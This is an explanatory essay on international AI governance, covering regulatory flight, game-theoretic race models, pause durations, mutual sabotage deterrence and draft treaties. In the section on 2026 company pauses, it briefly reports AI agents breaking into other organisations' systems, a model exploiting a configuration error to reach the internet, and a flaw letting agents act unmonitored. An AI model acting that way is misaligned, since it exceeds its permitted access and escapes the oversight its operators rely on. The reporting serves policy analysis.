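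There is no public evidence that a frontier AI developer has moved its headquarters or its training to escape an AI safety law, despite warnings that some would leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 opponents of a strict California bill warned that it would drive developers out, and the governor vetoed it. A milder law has applied there since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

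Companies have withheld products from some markets. In 2024 Meta chose not to offer the EU a new model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. This deprives European customers of a product, but the company does not evade any rule it would otherwise have broken.

These laws have been a weak test of whether developers would move to avoid regulation, because publishing a safety plan costs far less than moving. A limit on the size of training runs would cost developers much more. It would also have to apply where the training happens, since a company can train a model without selling it anywhere. So the rules that advocates of a slowdown want would give developers the most reason to move. American companies are already helping to build very large data centres in the Gulf for its power and investment, and developers could later use them to avoid stricter rules at home.

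### Do governments weaken rules to keep companies?

If an industry threatens to leave and the government drops a rule to keep it, no company moves, so relocation statistics don't show the threat's effect. Researchers have to look at changes in the law instead, and governments usually make those for a mix of reasons.

The EU's delay of part of its AI Act is the most prominent case. Supporters spoke of protecting European competitiveness, which suggests they feared losing business, but the official explanation is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it did not weaken the EU's rules on frontier AI. The same amendment banned AI systems that make intimate images of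 people without consent, and let the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, impose daily penalties for some continuing violations (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A government can also weaken a law by underfunding its enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

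Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, replacing its 2024 act with one that mainly requires notices. EPIC says the change removed many safety and testing requirements. But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original act, so the threat of losing in court may have mattered more than the fear that companies would leave. The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models but has still not introduced a bill. This could be because it wants to attract AI companies, but the delay alone doesn't prove that.

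National governments appeal to competition most openly when discussing foreign rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that 50 different sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)). He was worried that American companies would fall behind, rather than that they would leave. This kind of fear can weaken rules in every country at once, even if no company could move.

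### How rules spread

Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after California's limits on car exhaust, which other states and eventually the federal government adopted. The law professor Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect. A company must follow European rules to sell in Europe. If making a separate product for other markets costs more than following those rules everywhere, the company will follow them everywhere, and other countries get the European standard without passing a law.

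AI fits this account only in part. A developer usually trains one main model for the whole world, so a test done for EU regulators can reveal a danger to users in Brazil too. But a company can cheaply offer different versions of its software in different countries. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, the social network X said it would block some images of real people only where they were illegal. Rules about how a company tests a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules about what the finished product may do.

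Direct copying has been easier to observe. New York's governor had her state's bill rewritten to resemble California's. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan also uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million and its term "frontier AI framework" for a published safety plan. A law's language can also spread without equally strong penalties. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category similar to the EU's high-risk one, but its maximum fine is only about $20,000.

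Large powers can also spread rules by controlling supply or money. Kop describes a "Washington effect", in which American security rules on quantum technology and AI become the world's rules in practice. He contrasts it with a "Beijing effect" and says China presses South-East Asian countries to adopt its quantum standards in return for infrastructure funding.

Countries that have to follow foreign rules complain that they had no part in writing them. A developer in Kenya that wants European customers must comply with a law that Kenyans had no vote on. In 2024, a UN advisory group counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Some of these countries also benefit from foreign rules, because few of them acting alone could make OpenAI test a model. But rules made elsewhere may ignore their main concerns, such as how well a model works in local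 languages, and governments that had no say in the rules have less reason to help enforce them.

### The case for different rules

Countries that regulate differently can learn from one another. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence, although West Germany and Britain already allowed it. Doctors there soon linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the United States avoided most of the harm. If all countries had followed the German decision, many more children would have suffered. Britain's mitochondrial programme shows the opposite benefit, since permitting something under supervision produces evidence for more cautious countries.

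Differences in values are also a reason to let countries set their own rules. Germans and Britons disagree about embryo research on moral grounds that more data will not settle, and a single world rule would force one view on the other. Metzl would let each country write its own rules but still wants no "governance black holes", places without adequate rules.

Suppose five countries each have a competent AI regulator with a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and their mistakes are independent. If one regulator's warning is enough for all to act, the danger goes unnoticed only if all five miss it, a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if each has to stop dangerous work on its own territory, and one failure is enough for disaster, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A single world regulator would have a 20% chance of failure in both cases, so separate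 regulators are far better at noticing a danger but far worse at containing it. In practice, their mistakes would not be fully independent, because they rely on many of the same tests and company reports.

Setting a common minimum and letting each government go further would keep much of both advantages. Trahan's revised bill takes this approach within the United States. Doing the same between countries would require a treaty, or for many countries to copy one another's laws. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as stricter, which would be unclear if a country had tougher rules on reporting but weaker ones on testing.

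Differences between countries' rules do little damage when the harm stays in the country where people accepted the risk, as it mostly does with an employer's hiring software or a couple's choice of IVF treatment, or when other countries can refuse the product, as the EU can with an unsafe commercial AI model. But one country's weak rules can make everyone else's ineffective if the harm crosses borders, the dangerous work can move to that country, other countries can't keep out the result, and they can't withhold something the work needs. Research on pandemic viruses comes closest to meeting all these conditions today. Training frontier AI models doesn't yet meet the last condition, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, though that control will matter less as algorithms improve.

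## Why do rivals race, and what would let them stop?

A global limit on AI training needs the consent of competing companies and governments. Each might want the limit but still refuse to accept it first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when that refusal makes sense and what could change it.

### One set of numbers, two games

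Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it pulls ahead and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Suppose also that any race, by one side or both, has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster that leaves both sides with −10 instead of these payoffs. Racing alone then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*.

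| Outcome for one side | Average payoff | *p* = 0 | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 − 14*p* | 4 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both race | 2 − 12*p* | 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| It pauses alone | 1 − 11*p* | 1 | 0.45 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

If there is no risk of disaster, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects who each confess in the hope of a lighter sentence, even though both would do better if both kept quiet. A promise to pause would not stop the race on its own, because each side would gain by breaking it.

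Once *p* exceeds 1 in 14, or about 7%, racing alone is worth less than 3, so pausing is the best response to a rival who pauses. Racing is still the best response to a rival who races, because a side that pauses alone faces the same disaster and also falls behind. The game has become a *stag hunt*. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, so each stays if he expects the others to stay and leaves otherwise.

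How much trust a pause requires depends on the risk. At a *p* of 10%, pausing is the better bet only for a side that thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to pause too. At 20%, a 31% chance is enough. (The general formula is (1 − *p*)/13*p*.)

Each side also acts on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose one government puts it at 20% and the other at 5%. The less worried government expects 3.3 from racing while its rival pauses, so it races even then. If the more worried government foresees this, it races too, because it expects −0.4 from racing and −1.2 from pausing. More evidence of danger would change the outcome only if it led the less worried government to raise its estimate.

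This assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 10% to 20%, joining a race would be worth −0.4 and staying out −0.1, so a country would do better to pause, whatever its rival did. The case for pausing alone is strongest for someone who believes that a second racer adds this much risk. But if the first racer already takes the worst risks, staying out makes nobody much safer.

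### More competitors and closer races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The more care the winner took, the lower the chance of disaster.

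Suppose that skill and care both range from 0 to 1, that the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's care, and that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and takes less care to improve its chances.

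If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A leader who is 0.3 ahead can take a care level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the runner-up could win by taking almost none. When skill is evenly spread, one team's lead over the other averages a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams, and with five it is 83%. Less hostility would lower the risk. If the teams thought a rival's safe victory half as good as their own, the leader who is 0.3 ahead could take a care level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

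The result about information is a problem for people who want AI companies to be more open. In its November essay, OpenAI promised to publish regular measurements of how well its models predict text, as a rough indicator of their intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A company might learn from such figures that its rival is close behind, and take less care in order to stay ahead. (The figures would be an unreliable guide, since OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate them differently.) But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to race. Rivals who have agreed to pause need information to check that the others have paused too.

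In 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled races between countries. Their model combined the fears that drive a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first. Hatz highlights their finding that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. When rivals are nearly level, giving up a little safety can decide who wins, whereas a country far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

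They also found that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. A simple version of this follows from the payoffs in the table. Suppose two sides are pausing because *p* is 10%, and safety research then cuts it to 5%. Racing alone is now worth 3.3, so the pause collapses and the risk rises from zero to 5%. If the two sides had already been racing, the same research would have halved the risk. Safety research can therefore backfire in this way only if at least one side would otherwise have held back.

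### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two countries could keep to an agreed AI pause. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader, and each country's computing power doubles every six months. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

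The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means picking up the leader's methods. In Gan's example, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes longer to catch up than the six-month gap suggests. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *u* at 3.9 and *δ* at 13%, this comes to 12 months, twice the original lead.

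A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year to work on safety without falling behind. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% in an all-out race to 29%. If both countries pause for the same length of time, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27%, but together they can pause for longer. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the chance to 7%, and one of 36 months cuts it to 2.3%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause by both leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

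A pause also has to hold when countries are tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If a country catches a cheat in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1. With a chance *d* of timely detection, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*d*, which falls to 2.5, the payoff from pausing, when *d* is about 32%. So inspectors need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating unattractive. That protection is limited, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

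Inspectors have to catch a cheating country before it overtakes the paused leader, and halving the time it needs to do so doubles the monitoring required. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, and enough monitoring would cost each country 0.86. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing rather than racing, so neither will accept a higher cost than that. The cost reaches this limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

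The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating falls during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that began cheating one year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

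| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the range of the model ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
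| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more from keeping to it and less from cheating. Cheaper monitoring extends cooperation further, even without the shared research, and could allow a pause between countries with equal computing power, which is impossible at the original cost. Growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time, so an agreement that froze the number of chips would remove this particular deadline.

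A plan by the AI Futures Project has the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, which would take the pause far past all of these dates. But Gan presents the dates as illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for the example, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that inspections don't expose military secrets, and that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive defeat. In the simulation, though, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still finish first, because it could do its own research much faster.

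The dates also depend heavily on the assumed danger. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the simulation uses 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Gan finds that cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1, once enough safety research has been done, until month 10.4. At 28%, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately. These dates are less robust than the general point that a country can keep the same lead throughout a pause and still lose the time it would need to react to cheating.

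Gan also tests rules that one country adopts alone while the other races. One rule makes researchers use an older model, much as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. It lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power throughout, with 25% for safety, cuts the total risk to 41%. This is a reason to examine both when a rule slows development and by how much.

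### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with both games, since in each the best response to a rival who races is to race. It also fits Gan's model, in which a lead gives a country time to stop.

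Yet both leading companies paused some of their training that summer after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. By 19 August the commentator M.G. Siegler thought the frontier was "sort of paused". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The comparison's weak point is that officials penalise drivers who don't slow down, whereas no formal agreement bound the companies, as Siegler noted. Anthropic has said it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" (Nolan, 2026).

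OpenAI paused again in September, this time for its most capable models, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as a real competitive disadvantage and explains that the company decided on it without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. No rival announced a matching pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored.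 OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A rival without the evaluators' access to the company would have even less evidence for judging the repairs.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is moving over 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied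 with its progress by January.

OpenAI responded within hours with an essay of its own, but it did not announce a pause. The essay proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and loosening the limits as safety methods improve. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not specify what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The summer and September pauses are only modest evidence against the prisoner's dilemma. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so it has reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because Anthropic had no incident to repair. But the delay was only six weeks, and investors didn't seem to expect it to do much harm. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose 16%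 that day, though a broker's recommendation and the company's inclusion in a share index may have helped.

Companies might save money by slowing down together. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each more capable model costs far more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the companies stop trying to outspend each other. In Gan's example, saved development costs make up 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from a pause. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with the calls to slow down. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it would probably lose orders if they slowed down.

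A shared interest in higher profits also makes a joint slowdown legally risky. In a stag hunt, rivals who trust each other only need to agree on what to do, but competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem and wouldn't require the companies to trust one another.

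Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy also needs no agreement. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In terms of the table, competition for staff raises the payoff from being careful. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, which also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Recruits may well spread a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing test results, but they are less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

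### Are the United States and China racing?

President Trump replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", which treats *p* as zero because it leaves out any disaster the winner would share. Global Times complained that Amodei wanted to hold China back, which is an objection about trust. Both reactions point to continued racing, but for different reasons. Proof of danger might change the American position but would do little to reassure China. China has some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei's plan combines an offer of coordination with tighter controls on chips. But public statements are a poor guide to what governments would accept in private.

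Many scholars avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole. Hatz explains that they consider AI a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, so they speak of a "technology race", which may include an arms race in military uses. Countries can compete for prestige as well as security. Joslyn Barnhart found that prestige helped drive the race to the Moon, and it may also be driving the United States and China today. A government that mainly wants prestige might accept a slowdown that lets it share the credit, but not one that makes it look beaten.

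Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, objected in 2023 to comparing AI development to an arms race, because a country can win an arms race. She thought AI might be more like a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach the treasure by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints may drown them all. This situation resembles the stag hunt, and whether it describes AI depends on how dangerous it is to rush AI development.

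Others doubt that China is trying to win the race that Americans describe. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race could help to start one. China's 2025 "AI Plus" policy focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services. But the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that its goal is artificial general intelligence, and Chinese developers have rented advanced chips abroad. Even a government that isn't racing today could also start once its rival has stopped.

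The dispute affects how much the United States would lose by slowing down. If China mostly follows by copying, as the follower does in Gan's example, American companies partly set the pace for both countries, so slowing them would also slow China. If Chinese companies could keep up through their own research, they would catch up much sooner. The 81% share for diffusion can't settle this, because Gan derived it from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time rather than from measurements of Chinese research. The answer may also have changed since 2025, as models have begun to speed up AI research.

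### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals who don't trust each other might hold back because each can wreck the other's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this idea and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build it.

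MAIM does not require governments to agree that AI itself is dangerous. If *p* in the table is zero and successful sabotage cuts the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average when sabotage works more than half the time. Even a government that cares only about winning could then conclude that pausing is the best response to a rival who pauses.

The comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weak because the two require states to act at different times. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know how close the rival is. If it waits too long, it may lose its only chance, which gives a nervous government a reason to attack on poor evidence. Both rivals also have nuclear weapons, and a strike on a data centre could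 escalate.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a similar situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI. They rate the risk of war in this situation as high, the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and the risk of misuse by terrorists and other groups as low. They think it is stable only if countries can see much of each other's AI projects and can disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Security would also have to be good enough to keep criminals from stealing a model, yet poor enough to let a foreign government spy on and sabotage the project. A company that improves its defences, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did this autumn, makes MAIM less reliable.

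In another proposal in Hatz, Seth Baum and his co-authors suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That threat would protect data centres, whereas MAIM depends on their being vulnerable. A country that deterred sabotage in this way would be free to race.

Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. The bombing of 2025 deprived outsiders of much of the knowledge they would need to judge whether to attack again. In both cases, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

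Barnett and Scher would rather have countries build the means to halt AI development together, and they ask whether credible promises not to attack, or a share in AI's benefits, could turn a standoff into a verified agreement. The standoff might itself give governments a reason to admit inspectors, because a country that expects a rival to bomb its data centres on suspicion could benefit from showing the rival what is inside.

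## What would an agreement to slow AI contain, and how close is one?

Several researchers have proposed terms for an agreement to slow AI. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

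*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar limit on compute and examines how that limit should end. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares types of arrangement instead of drafting a treaty. The option it rates easiest to set up, NPT+, would let a few powers keep advanced AI, stop it from spreading further, and compensate everyone else with a share of the benefits.

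| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, groups of chips, and research | Compute used in training | The spread of advanced AI beyond a few powers |
| Who joins first | The United States and China | China and the NATO countries | The leading powers |
| Who inspects | A new technical body, and the two powers separately | Left to other proposals | Mostly national governments, through export controls and intelligence |
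| What follows a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Mainly a loss of reputation, perhaps sanctions | Loss of benefits, and pressure from the leading powers |
| How it ends | When the United States and China both agree | A review after five years | No set end |

### Where to set the limit

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody can recall those whose weights are public, so the draft would let people use them but ban large amounts of further training on them.

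The draft sets a low number because nobody can predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. A numerical limit also spares inspectors from having to test for superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

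A low limit is harder to police. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, about 290 chips can reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and that many would fit in an ordinary commercial building. According to the paper, intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 advanced chips, but a site that size could perform about 35 times the limit in the same 100 days.

The draft therefore also controls chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the limit, even at an optimistic speed. To find groups that were not declared, governments would use sales records, interviews with technicians, and informants. Other members would offer the informants asylum. The plan works only if each government searches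 its own territory honestly.

A treaty could also postpone the limit. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which a pause would begin only when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, found the risks unacceptable. Governments could sign it without agreeing that AI is dangerous today. But Scher and colleagues warn against waiting, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how developers train the next one.

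The same warning now applies to their own draft, which concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. Models have since begun to speed up that research, so inspectors might already need to check what chips are doing when they run existing models. The authors expect this to be much harder than monitoring training.

### Would research have to stop too?

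If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Finke accepts that a limit on compute would not pause AI, since better data and algorithms would keep improving it. A fixed limit would only slow AI, and its effect would weaken every year. The effect might weaken more slowly than this calculation suggests, because researchers need large training runs to discover and test some improvements.

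Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict the research. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers spread training across hidden sites, or produce better AI chips. Where the technical body prohibited such work outright, members could not fund, publish or teach it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they fear sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress.

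Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It is still uncertain whether the law violates free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would also be harder to make secret, because AI researchers have published their methods for decades, whereas nuclear weapons research began inside a closed military project.

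The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials could interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the paper concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing. The ban would probably end most open publication, since most researchers obey the law, but it could not guarantee that progress would stop.

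### Who inspects, and who can refuse?

American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing every training run above 10²² FLOP. The technical body would also use cameras, measure power use, and rerun part of a declared computation to check it. It would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own intelligence operations. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, by the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), also assumes that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

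The draft is weakest on secret sites. If a member suspects one, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

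Refusing an inspection would at least alert the other side. Still, Baruch faced the same difficulty in 1946, when he tried to remove the veto over punishments. Washington and Beijing may refuse any treaty that lets others inspect them against their will, but without that power, inspections would require their consent even where trust is lowest.

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept such limits. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The countries that gave up biological weapons, for example, could rely on nuclear ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite, fits this pattern more than it contradicts it. The leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the treaty, but they remained free to build many other kinds, and it lapsed in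 1936 after Japan gave notice.

Hunt argues that no country wants to lose control of its own military systems. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't cover the less capable systems that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also forbid.

### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want rules that also affect countries that haven't signed. Only members could buy AI chips and the machines that make them, which would give other countries a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first respond with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could seize its chips, or sabotage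 or bomb its data centres.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to take part in this, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. Under the draft, they would also be asked not to retaliate. A country that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the Executive Council would review the attack.

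A treaty can't bind a country that has not accepted it, so the draft bases this clause on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but far fewer would extend this to a computing project that might become dangerous. The review would also offer little protection against strikes by the two leading powers. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

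The precedents offered are the Stuxnet worm and the 2025 strikes on Iran, although the strikes also left inspectors unable to track Iran's uranium. It is hard to imagine any member bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country such as Russia or India. The threat would be more credible against smaller states, but those are also the easiest to stop with export controls instead of force.

Unlike the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, the draft gives a suspected country a formal way to clear itself before anyone attacks it. Its drafters acknowledge that a treaty could leave the use of force unmentioned, as similar treaties often do, but they think spelling it out makes it a better deterrent and harder to misuse.

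### How would the limits end?

Finke compared earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. Most set out how a country may leave, but none defines the success that would allow the whole treaty to end. An AI agreement needs such a definition more than most, because its members would be giving up benefits they hope to enjoy later.

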